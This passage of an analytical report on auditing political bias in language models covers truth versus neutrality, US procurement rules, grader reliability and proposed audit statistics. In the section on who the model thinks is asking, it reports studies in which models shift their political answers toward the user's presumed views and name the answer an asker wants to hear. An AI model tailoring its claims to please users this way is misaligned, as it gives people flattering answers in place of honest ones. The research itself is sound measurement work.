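With d' at 2.12 and Garrett and Bond's mix of claims, this comes to −0.48 for the left and +0.72 for the right, a much larger difference than in the example. But someone who makes a true claim can reasonably complain if the model rejects it because others on the same side have made false ones. We would object to a teacher who marked an essay down because the writer's classmates had done badly, even if this made the marks slightly more accurate on average.

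A tester can avoid the dispute by using equal numbers of true and false claims on each side and saying so in the prompt. The model then has no statistical reason to be more sceptical of one side. Any remaining difference in thresholds could come from one side's claims being more plausible, so the false claims also need to be equally plausible on both sides.

Equal numbers of claims also prevent a less obvious error. The formulas don't work when a model accepts every true claim or no false ones, because z is infinite at 100% and 0%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of claims accepted and 1 to the total. Applied to a perfect model on Garrett and Bond's statements, it gives thresholds of −0.19 for the left and +0.30 for the right. This gap comes entirely from the unequal numbers of claims, although it looks like a clear preference for the left.

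Leading models will often get near-perfect scores on well-known claims from 2019, so this is a practical concern. Testers can use claims that are newer than the model's training data and turn off web search, so that the model has to judge by plausibility. They can also ask the model to rate how likely each claim is to be true and calculate discernment from those ratings, much as Garrett and Bond did with their four-point scale.

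### Training for truth

An early experiment suggests that training a model to be truthful may not make it neutral, so developers may not be able to avoid the problem that way. During training, developers use reward models to score possible answers, and the main model learns to produce the kind that score well. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements, then checked whether they also preferred one side's politics.

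The team trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, using four separate collections of true and false answers, for 12 combinations of size and collection. One collection covered facts from Wikipedia, another covered science, a third had questions designed to draw false answers from language models, and the last had simple everyday facts. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

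The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that the models favour left-leaning statements because those statements are more often true. When we combine the overall lean in the team's regression with the adjustment for each topic, left-leaning statements score 0.23 points higher on labour unions, 0.11 on renewable energy and 0.07 on climate change. Right-leaning statements score 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxation. If the lean simply reflected which side has the facts right, we'd expect it to be strongest on climate change, where the basic science is settled, rather than on unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

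Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. They removed the political content they found in the training data, about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and the lean still appeared. They then checked whether true answers and left-leaning statements shared a style, such as fewer uses of "not". A very simple model that used only short word sequences learned a similar lean from the everyday facts, but not from the other three collections. The researchers left the cause open, though they suspect that models may pick up political associations before the truthfulness training starts. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, made one side's more plausible.

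This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The largest model it trained had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than leading systems, and a reward model's scores may not predict what a finished chatbot says. It is still a useful warning that developers can't assume that neutral-looking training data will produce neutral results. Anthropic's recent even-handedness scores suggest that later training can make a model help both sides equally, but they don't measure which side's claims the model is more likely to treat as true.

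### Equal essays on a settled fact

Suppose an even-handedness test pairs a prompt for a persuasive essay saying that fraud changed the winner of the 2020 presidential election with a prompt for one saying that it didn't. If the model writes a better essay for the second prompt, the test may count the pair as a failure, even though the facts support that essay.

There are reasons to want two equally good essays. A debating student may have to defend a position nobody in the room believes, and a novelist may need a convincing conspiracy theorist. Someone who wants to argue a relative out of a false belief needs to know the best case for it. The user also isn't deceived, because they asked for a one-sided essay. The main objection is that other people may read the essay without knowing that the user asked for only one side. Garrett and Bond describe a similar dilemma for news platforms, which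 risk censorship if they unfairly suppress one side's claims and false equivalence if they promote trivial stories just to include both sides.

A fair response depends largely on whether the user wants information or advocacy. If the user asks who won in 2020, giving both views equal space is false balance, and fairness doesn't require it. If the user clearly asks for advocacy, a developer can reasonably allow it, refuse it, or allow it with a factual note. But the developer can't reasonably choose one policy for the left's falsehoods and another for the right's.

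A fair test of that policy would compare one falsehood with another rather than with the truth. A good counterpart to the 2020 claim is the claim that Russian hackers changed vote counts in 2016 to make Trump president. Russia did interfere in that election, but there is no good evidence that it altered any votes. Both claims allege a stolen presidential election, and each suits a different party. Suppose a model writes the 2016 essay in nine of ten attempts and the 2020 essay in three. A difference in truth might justify that gap if the tester had compared the 2020 claim with its denial, but it can't when both claims are false.

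Including topics where one side is false also affects the headline score. Suppose six of the 150 topics in a test like Anthropic's set a well-established fact against its denial. With nine pairs per topic, a model that always wrote the better essay for the fact would fail 54 of 1,350 pairs and could score no more than 96%. Another model could reach 100% by arguing just as persuasively for the denials. Unless the tester reports these topics separately, readers can't tell whether a score slightly below 100% reflects favouritism or a reluctance to argue for falsehoods.

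### What the US government requires

An executive order of July 2025 requires the models the US government buys to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

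In theory, these principles are compatible. A model that says climate change is real isn't manipulating its answer to help Democrats, even if the answer does help them. The order also allows a one-sided essay if a user requests it. But the ban on encoding judgements applies to intentional acts by developers, and a test of answers can't reveal intentions. Ditto et al.'s distinction between process and outcome applies here too, because the order partly prohibits a process, while the most obvious way to check compliance is to look at outcomes.

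In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires new contracts for LLMs to include both principles, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Every seller must provide basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, and the memo gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example. It doesn't specify how to score the pairs, how large a difference is acceptable, or what to do when one prompt in a pair rests on a false claim.

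OMB recognises that truth-seeking and neutrality matter to different degrees in different uses. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, it says truth-seeking is likely to matter more. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies have since taken somewhat different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, drafted its own contract clause. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that technology companies had major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles". The final version removes most uses of that phrase and drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements, according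 to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

The GSA kept some neutrality provisions. The government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's answers significantly more biased or less truthful. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from the agency's normal regulations. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says formal rulemaking will follow.

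The Pentagon stayed closer to the original order. Its memo of 20 October 2026 requires compliance with the White House directives and provides template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Military buyers can adapt the templates to the purpose and risk of each purchase, so a company that sells the same model to several agencies may face different contract wording. None of these documents sets a numerical standard for neutrality.

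### Sorting the items

Testers can avoid much of the conflict between truth and neutrality if, before running the test, they sort items into settled facts, questions on which the evidence is disputed, and questions of values, because equal treatment means something different for each.

| Type of item | Example | What to expect from a fair model | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Did fraud change the winner of the 2020 election? | The correct answer, whichever side it helps | Mistakes in each direction, discernment and thresholds |
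| Disputed evidence | Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment? | An accurate account of the evidence and its uncertainty | Whether the model judges studies by the same standard when their results are reversed |
| Value question | Should abortion be legal? | Equal help for both sides, and no side taken by default | The treatment gap on well-matched paired prompts |

For settled facts, the tester should compare the model's net lean with that of an accurate model instead of with zero. Suppose the correct answers to 20 factual questions favour the left 14 times and the right six times. An accurate model's net lean is (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.40. If the tested model gives 16 answers that favour the left and four that favour the right, its net lean is +0.60, and only the extra 0.20 needs explaining. Two mistakes in the left's favour could produce it. A model with one mistake in each direction would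 also have a net lean of +0.40, so the tester should report the number of mistakes as well.

A fair answer reflects the balance of the evidence, even when that balance isn't 50–50. If 12 of 16 good studies find that a policy has little effect, a fair summary will state that most of the evidence points that way and explain why the other four disagree. To check for a double standard, the tester can reverse a study's results and see whether the AI judges its methods differently, or present strong and weak arguments for each side and see whether the AI judges them by the same standard.

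Many political questions combine all three types. Whether the US should adopt a carbon tax depends partly on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, which is settled. It also depends on how much the tax would cost households, which economists can dispute, and on how much people today owe to future generations, which is a question of values. A tester can write a separate item for each part. A model might then get full marks on one item for stating the science firmly and lose marks on another for treating the tax as the only reasonable response.

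The sorting is open to partisan bias, since each side would like its own beliefs to count as settled. A panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, advised by experts, can sort the items before anyone sees the model's answers. Suppose the panel agrees on 90 of 100 items, but its liberals call the other ten settled in the left's favour and its conservatives call them disputed. If the model gives the left's answer to all ten without qualification, it has made no mistakes by the liberals' classification and ten overconfident claims by the conservatives'. The tester should publish both results and list the ten items, so that readers can check the evidence on each.

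## Who the model thinks is asking, and who grades the answers

An audit with well-chosen and well-matched items can still go wrong if the model tailors its answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking, or if the grader is politically biased.

### Changing only the asker

People answer surveys differently depending on who interviews them. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether models do something similar. In April 2026 they gave six models three sets of questions: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's national surveys. They then repeated the test, the quiz and the 500 most divisive survey questions with several opening lines about the asker. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

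Törnberg and Schimmel began some prompts with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" and others with the same line but "progressive Democrat" instead. They kept the questions and answer options the same. For each survey question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to the answers of Democrats or Republicans who had taken the same survey.

| Asker | Share of the 500 questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
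|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Not stated | 70% to 77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

By default, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions. The lean was smaller across the full 1,540 survey questions, where the models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63%. The conservative opening line moved five of the six models right of centre on the Political Compass Test. On the 500 questions, it also cut the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive line raised that share by only 10 to 17 points. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far the models' answers were from each party's. By that measure, the shift towards the conservative asker was eight times as large as the shift towards the progressive one.

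Törnberg and Schimmel argue that introducing the asker as progressive changes the models' answers little because the models already assume the asker wants left-wing answers. When asked to describe who was asking a prompt that didn't specify, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar in 94% of 353 usable descriptions. The models were also asked which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive questions. When the prompt didn't introduce the asker, they named the answer most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, part of the lean found in ordinary audits comes from models giving auditors the answers they seem to want.

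### A ceiling and a real lean

The progressive line may also have a smaller effect because fewer answers are left for it to change. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer to 74 of 100 questions by default and, when told the asker's side, switches 60% of the answers that don't suit that side. It would change 44 answers for a conservative asker and 16 for a progressive one. Both figures fall within the ranges Törnberg and Schimmel found, even though this model accommodates both sides at the same rate.

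The eightfold figure exaggerates the difference further. In the main experiment, each model answered each question once, while the people in Pew's surveys disagreed among themselves. If 80% of Democrats support a policy and the model supports it too, its distance from Democrats is 0.2, the smallest that a single answer allows. A progressive asker therefore can't move the model closer to Democrats on that question, but a conservative asker can still move it a long way.

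Törnberg and Schimmel consider a possible ceiling effect and point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80). This is good evidence against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative users. But it doesn't show that the default lean comes from an imagined auditor, because a model that gives more left-wing answers has more of them to switch. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of statistical significance.

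The 75% figure is ambiguous too. If a model's training makes one answer seem correct, the model may also name it as the answer a researcher wants to hear, in which case the expectation would result from the lean rather than cause it. When the models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. And if the lean came mainly from accommodating a left-wing academic, it should shrink when somebody else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel tried an ordinary American, a student and a retiree, and each moved the answers less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did.

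A rough calculation can separate the model's own lean from the asker's influence. If the two partisan opening lines are equally strong, their effects should cancel out when we average the results. To allow for the ceiling, we can average log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], instead of percentages. Using the middle of each range in the table gives

progressive asker (89%): ln(0.89 / 0.11) = 2.09

conservative asker (28.5%): ln(0.285 / 0.715) = −0.92

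average: 0.59, which corresponds to 64%.

By default, the models were closer to Democrats on about 74% of divisive questions. By this estimate, the share would still be 64% after the askers' politics cancelled out, and the other ten points would come from the default asker. The switching example fits the results about as well, but in it none of the lean comes from the asker. The models therefore most likely have a real left lean on these questions and also accommodate the user. Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the lean would disappear with a truly neutral prompt.

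Some of the conservative shift may come from models reading "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one, rather than from accommodating the asker. Another opening line avoids this ambiguity by introducing the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It shifted the models' answers in the same direction, but less.

Models accommodated left- and right-leaning users much more evenly in a test that gave them more room to shift in either direction. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, 13 models gave opinions on short news items that contained evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing position. Some prompts also described the user as one of nine types of American voter. All 13 models shifted towards the user's presumed politics. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the two most responsive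 models moved by up to 9 points for right-leaning users and 7 points for left-leaning ones. The prompts that described a user also told the model it was writing for that user, which may have encouraged more tailoring than a passing remark would.

In the same experiment, models reacted differently to different types of cue. Llama 3.3 70B was among the models least affected by a description of the user but was the most affected by a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 was highly sensitive to descriptions but moved away from stated opinions. Other identities may matter less than party. Abboud and colleagues found that telling a model the user's nationality often changed its analysis of a conflict, but overall the changes only slightly favoured the user's country.

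### A second row for the audit

Varying whether the user is liberal or conservative restores the second row that most AI audits lack. The rows now represent users instead of judges. A third row, for users who don't state a side, lets auditors measure separately how much the model accommodates each side. The table shows invented helpfulness scores out of ten.

| Asker | Left-side request | Right-side request | Treatment gap |
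|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 8.6 | 7.2 | +1.4 |
| Not stated | 8.2 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| Conservative | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

Accommodation to liberals is the amount by which the gap grows when the asker is liberal, and accommodation to conservatives is the amount by which it shrinks when the asker is conservative:

liberals: 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8

conservatives: 0.6 − 0.0 = 0.6

total: 1.4 − 0.0 = 1.4.

If the left-side requests were easier by 0.5, that advantage would be part of all three gaps and would cancel when one gap is subtracted from another. The tester can therefore measure accommodation without first proving that the items match. The model's own tilt cancels too, so the test measures only how much the model's treatment of left and right depends on the user. Measuring the tilt itself still requires a careful comparison of the two sides.

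Without the middle row, the tester would know only the total of 1.4 and couldn't tell which side the model accommodates more. But the middle row's prompt, which states no side, may still suggest one, as Törnberg and Schimmel argue. Scores near the top of the scale would also bring back the ceiling problem.

### Models that play partisans

Other experiments give the political identity to the model instead of the user. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender and found effects similar to motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models with a neutral persona endorsed few messages that used persuasion techniques. Partisan personas produced larger differences,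 which varied in size and direction with the topic and technique.

Models without a persona behave differently. The replication paper repeated four political experiments, originally run on 8,558 people, with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. Across the four experiments, no model's answers had a strong positive correlation with the human results. Several models also gave too few usable answers to compare, including Claude Haiku 4.5 in all four experiments.

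This suggests that the human-like pattern in persona experiments depends heavily on the persona. It is not strong evidence that the models are unbiased, because a request to justify one's party affiliation can hardly motivate a model that has none.

Suppose a model told to act as a conservative Republican misreads Kahan and colleagues' gun-control tables when the correct answer favours gun control, and makes the opposite mistakes when told to act as a liberal. These results show that the model can imitate both kinds of partisan, but without a persona it might read every table correctly or it might favour the left. To find out, the tester has to run the tables without a persona.

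The imitations may also be poor. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models' predictions of Americans' policy opinions with a large election survey and found large differences between models, weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. If a conservative persona reasons worse than a liberal one, the model may have learned a caricature of conservatives. The result wouldn't show that conservatives reason worse or that the model gives conservative users less help.

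In the experiment with user descriptions, five of the models also played a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona changed where a model's answers started on the political scale but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user could move them. Companies should therefore not expect a centrist persona to stop a chatbot from accommodating users.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

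A grader can add a bias of its own. If g is the amount by which the grader favours left-side answers, the treatment gap becomes

T = t + d + g,

where t is the model's tilt and d is the item difference. Subtracting one asker's gap from another's removes g along with d, as long as the grader's lean stays the same for both. In an ordinary audit with one row, g remains in the result.

Testers usually check a grader by comparing it with another. Anthropic did this for answers to 250 of its paired prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

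The 92% looks less impressive once we allow for chance. Most pairs are even-handed, so two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the graders achieve:

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

Anthropic reports almost the same kappa, 0.55, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. If each grader fails 10% of the pairs and they disagree on 8%, both fail the same 6%, and each fails another 4% alone. They then agree on fewer than half of the 14% that at least one of them fails, and those are the pairs an audit looks for.

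Anthropic acknowledges that the imbalance distorts these figures and regards the human result as a better benchmark. But the models' higher agreement shows only that they are more consistent than people. If two graders are both slightly more impressed by arguments about fairness than by arguments about tradition, they will make the same mistakes on the same essays, which will raise their agreement. Human graders with different politics may agree less because some of them notice those mistakes.

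*PoliticsBench* puts models in 20 role-played political disputes and scores their responses from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Its three graders, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had leaned different ways in their own responses in early tests. They agreed closely when grading, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. But in a calibration test, all three scored a response written to be balanced as left of centre, at 15.5 on average.

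If the same error affected every response, correcting it would lower Claude's benchmark score from 24.8 to 9.3 and Grok's from −7.8 to −23.3. Grok would look clearly right-leaning instead of close to the centre. A single control response is too little to justify this correction, and that response may not have been perfectly balanced. Still, the control result shows that choosing graders with different leanings doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel out.

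Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a similar shift when models classified news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. These results suggest that a grader can also mistake neutral answers for left-wing ones and so exaggerate a model's lean. Critics often worry about the opposite error, in which a left-leaning grader mistakes left-wing answers for neutral ones.

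Even identical instructions don't ensure that graders apply the same standard. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 accepted neutral non-answers. Anthropic found that GPT-5 also passed some pairs that Claude failed, in which both sides got useful help but one side got deeper arguments and better evidence. The overall agreement rate therefore doesn't show a disagreement that matters most for the lowest-scoring model. More grading by the same two models wouldn't settle which standard is right, because that depends on what the audit means by equal help.

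### What users see as slanted

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

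*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which came closest to neutral. In one example of the slant, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

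One objection is that these ratings also reflect the raters' politics. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven and thought it was weaker. Averaging the two parties' ratings gives the correct result only if both parties are equally biased, as with a mixed panel that checks items. The direction of the slant is easier to defend than its size, because partisan bias should make Democrats less likely to notice a left slant, so their ratings are good evidence that one exists.

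In a later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports new ratings from late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models, and participants overall rated Grok the most left-leaning. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts. Both results can be right, because participants rated answers to neutral questions, while most of Anthropic's prompts are requests for help with one side's case.

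Perceived slant doesn't measure accuracy, since, as Hall acknowledges, people may see a correct answer as slanted or a false one as neutral. He and his colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that depend largely on values, but it would return on topics such as climate change or election fraud. Tone can also sway raters. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people rated them as less biased and of higher quality. People might also give an evasive answer better ratings if it used these words.

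Still, Hall makes a good case against letting companies use their own models as graders. He reports that AI graders' assessments of slant often differ from the public's, and argues that people are unlikely to trust a company that grades its own work. But public ratings are too expensive to repeat for every new model, and Hall says AI can't yet predict them accurately.

### Hiding names and swapping the order

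Some grader errors are easy to detect or remove. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists known weaknesses of AI graders, including sensitivity to an answer's position and length and a preference for the grader's own writing. Suppose a grader adds 0.3 points to whichever answer comes first, and the left-side answer is better by 0.2. The left-side answer will appear to lead by 0.5 when it comes first and trail by 0.1 when it comes second. Averaging the two results gives the correct 0.2, whereas an audit that always put the left-side answer first would report 0.5.

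In their study of international conflicts, Abboud and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade every pair in both orders. They also replaced the country names in a sample of prompts and answers to hide the countries from the grader. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the grader's own attitudes to the countries had little effect. Masking the names works well here because the two versions differ only in those names. Masking can't hide the politics of essays for and against gun control, though a tester can still hide which model wrote them.

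Abboud and colleagues repeated the grading with GLM-4.7, a model from another developer. Its scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's on the 15-point scale, but it ranked the tested models almost identically, and the two graders led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. This supports claims about which model is less even-handed, but not a fixed pass mark, because a model could pass with one grader and fail with the other. Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the AI scores. On the randomly chosen half, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between them and Claude. Agreement was lower on the other half, which the team had chosen because the two AI graders disagreed on those pairs.

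Another useful check is to use graders with different political leanings. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score American news programmes from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). It compared those scores with those of trained human raters and repeated the main analysis on a random sample with four other models of varying leanings, and the findings held. The three broadcast networks also had median scores between 49.5 and 50, so GPT-4o showed no sign of mistaking ordinary news for left-wing content. AI graders may therefore do better on some kinds of text than on others, and a check on television transcripts can't replace one on chatbot answers.

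A tester can plant known flaws to look for an error that all the graders share. Suppose a mixed panel picks 200 pairs of equally good essays, one from each side. The tester deletes the main evidence from the left-side essay in 100 pairs and from the right-side essay in the other 100, then asks the grader which essay in each pair is better. If the grader rejects 90 of the damaged right-side essays but only 70 of the damaged left-side ones, it may be more lenient toward the left. The deleted evidence might also have mattered more on one side, so the panel should judge the damaged essays too. If the panel considers the damage equal, the 20-point difference suggests that the grader favors the left, even if every other AI grader gives the same result.

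## Proposed standards for a symmetric audit

When Anthropic released its paired prompts in 2025, it invited other companies to help create a shared standard. The proposals below are a candidate for that standard, listed in the order an auditor would need them. They are meant to produce an audit whose result liberals and conservatives would both accept, even if one side disliked it.

### Designing the items

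An auditor should first name the kind of bias the audit measures: unequal help, a left or right lean, unequal accuracy, or a tendency to adapt to the user's politics. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so nobody can check a claim that it is "unbiased" without knowing which kind is meant.

The auditor should then define the item population in writing and report two results for it, one in which every topic counts equally and one in which topics are weighted by how often people ask about them. Equal weights make unequal treatment easier to detect, while usage weights show what a typical user experiences. However, the usage data is held mainly by developers and goes out of date quickly. According to Anthropic's figures, elections made up about 9% of political conversations on Claude.ai in the US in one week before the 2026 midterms, and roughly half on Election Day. Most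 people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. A representative set should therefore carry a date and include far more plain questions than requests for partisan essays.

Equal numbers of items should point left and right. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the Political Compass Test by hand and found 36 right-wing statements, 20 left-wing ones and six with no political content. On their scale from −2 to 2, a model that mildly agreed with everything would score

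(36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26,

which is right of centre, without preferring either side. The imbalance therefore strengthens their finding of a left lean. In another test it could create a lean from nothing. Checking for it takes a few hours.

Each topic needs a label-swapped item, a mirrored pair and a pair of naturally worded requests, which triples the work of writing items. No single form is both closely matched and realistic, but if all three show a gap in the same direction, badly matched items become a less likely explanation.

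A panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives should rate how well the two versions of each prompt match before any model answers them, because a consistent advantage for one side's prompts would look like favouritism by the model. These ratings are enough to reject bad pairs, but correcting a model's score requires ratings on the same scale as the grader's. To get them, skilled writers could answer both prompts in a pair, with the same time for each, and the panel could score these reference answers out of ten. OpenAI already writes reference answers, though for a different purpose. This is the most expensive of the proposals, since 200 pairs with 20 raters per answer would require 8,000 ratings.

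The panel should also consult experts and sort the items into settled facts, disputed evidence and questions of values, and the auditor should never average across these classes. A fair model's gap is zero on well-matched value questions but can be large on settled facts, so it's unclear what a fair model's combined average should be. Separate estimates are less precise, because the standard error for a class of 100 items is 1.7 times that for a pool of 300.

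### Running and scoring the test

Every request should come from a liberal, a conservative and someone who states no side, because many models adapt to the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting how far the answers move as a separate result, since a model that one opening line can flip poses different problems from a model with a fixed lean. A non-political introduction is a useful extra control. When they introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, no model's share of answers closer to Democrats moved by more than five percentage points, so the large shift for conservative askers wasn't a reaction to introductions in general.

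The auditor also needs non-political control pairs and a second wording of each request, because two answers can differ for reasons unrelated to politics. In April 2026 Anthropic described a test of whether its models looked up current information about the midterms, which used more than 200 questions, each worded three ways. A political audit could also vary the wording, though adding a second version of each request would double the number of answers. Rewording is probably a better use of money than repeating identical multiple-choice questions, because the models mostly chose the same options when Törnberg and Schimmel asked their 500 survey questions three more times. Refusals can be less stable, so auditors should try borderline requests at least ten times.

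Auditors should report the signed gap, the unsigned gap and the refusal rate for each side, because any one of them alone can hide a bias. The way they score refusals also affects the gap. Suppose a model earns 8 out of 10 for every answer but refuses 10 of 100 right-side requests and no left-side ones. If the auditor drops the refusals, both sides average 8.0 and the gap is zero. If a refusal scores 0, the right-side average falls to 7.2 and the gap is +0.8. Törnberg and Schimmel excluded the 5% to 7% of answers that they couldn't convert to a score, a common practice that can hide one-sided refusals. Auditors should count such answers by side. They should also set a minimum average score, since a model that gave everyone useless answers would have no gap. Reporting these figures takes little extra work because the auditor already has the data.

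Finally, AI graders from several companies should score the answers with the models' names hidden, and people from both the left and the right should score a sample. Graders from one company may favor the kind of answers its models write. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that their results may partly reflect this, because one Claude model wrote their training answers and another graded the test. Human ratings add a check that doesn't depend on any company's model. Andrew Hall, whose team had the public judge slant, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that such ratings give policymakers "a way to start evaluating bias".

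The machine part of all this is manageable. With 200 political topics and 50 controls, three forms of item, two sides, three askers and two wordings, the model writes

250 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 9,000 answers,

or 4,500 pairs. Three AI graders that assess each pair in both orders make 27,000 judgements. If two liberals and two conservatives also rate a tenth of the pairs, that adds 1,800 human ratings.

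### Equivalence testing

A developer usually wants to show that its model has no meaningful bias, but an ordinary significance test can't show that. The test assumes there is no gap and checks whether the data rule this out, so a company that wants to pass has a reason to run a small, noisy audit. Suppose an audit has 20 topics, an average gap of 0.40 on a ten-point scale, and a standard deviation of 1.2 between topics. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.96. Because this includes zero, the auditor could truthfully report no significant bias, even though the real gap might be almost a full point.

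An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor fixes a margin, M, which is the largest gap that everyone agrees to treat as negligible. The test then starts by assuming that the true gap is at least that large, and the data have to show otherwise in both directions:

gap + 1.645 × SE < M

gap − 1.645 × SE > −M.

SE is the standard error of the average gap. Each line is a one-sided test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model whose true gap is exactly at the margin. Passing both tests is equivalent to having the whole 90% confidence interval between −M and M. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

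Noise now counts against the model. A developer that wants to pass needs enough topics, and a tighter margin requires many more. If the true gap is zero and s is the standard deviation between topics, the number of topics that gives a model an 80% chance of passing is about

k = (2.93 × s / M)².

If s is 1.2, an audit needs roughly 140 topics for a margin of 0.30, 310 for 0.20 and 1,240 for 0.10.

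Auditors have to set the margin without using the audit's results. One option is to show people pairs of answers with known differences in score and find the smallest difference that most of them notice. Another is to use the gaps between non-political control pairs, on the grounds that nobody would call a political gap of that size favouritism. If the two methods give different margins, an auditor could reasonably use the smaller. The margin of 0.30 used below is only an illustration.

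### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 200 topics, all of them questions of values, with a margin of 0.30. The left-side answers average 7.9 out of 10 and the right-side answers average 7.7, so the treatment gap is +0.20. The standard deviation of the gap across topics is 1.2.

SE = 1.2 / √200 = 0.085

90% interval = 0.20 ± 1.645 × 0.085 = 0.06 to 0.34

The model fails because the upper end of the interval is above 0.30. The true gap could still be below 0.30, as the best estimate is, and the same average over 800 topics would give an interval of 0.13 to 0.27, which passes. The audit shows that the model probably leans left and that the auditor can't yet call the lean negligible.

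The item difference could account for part of this. Suppose the mixed panel scored the reference answers and found the left-side ones better by 0.15, with a standard error of 0.06. If the requests on the left really are easier to answer well, a perfectly fair model would also show a gap of about 0.15. Subtracting it leaves 0.05. The panel's uncertainty adds to the audit's own:

SE = √(0.085² + 0.06²) = 0.104

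90% interval = 0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.104 = −0.12 to 0.22

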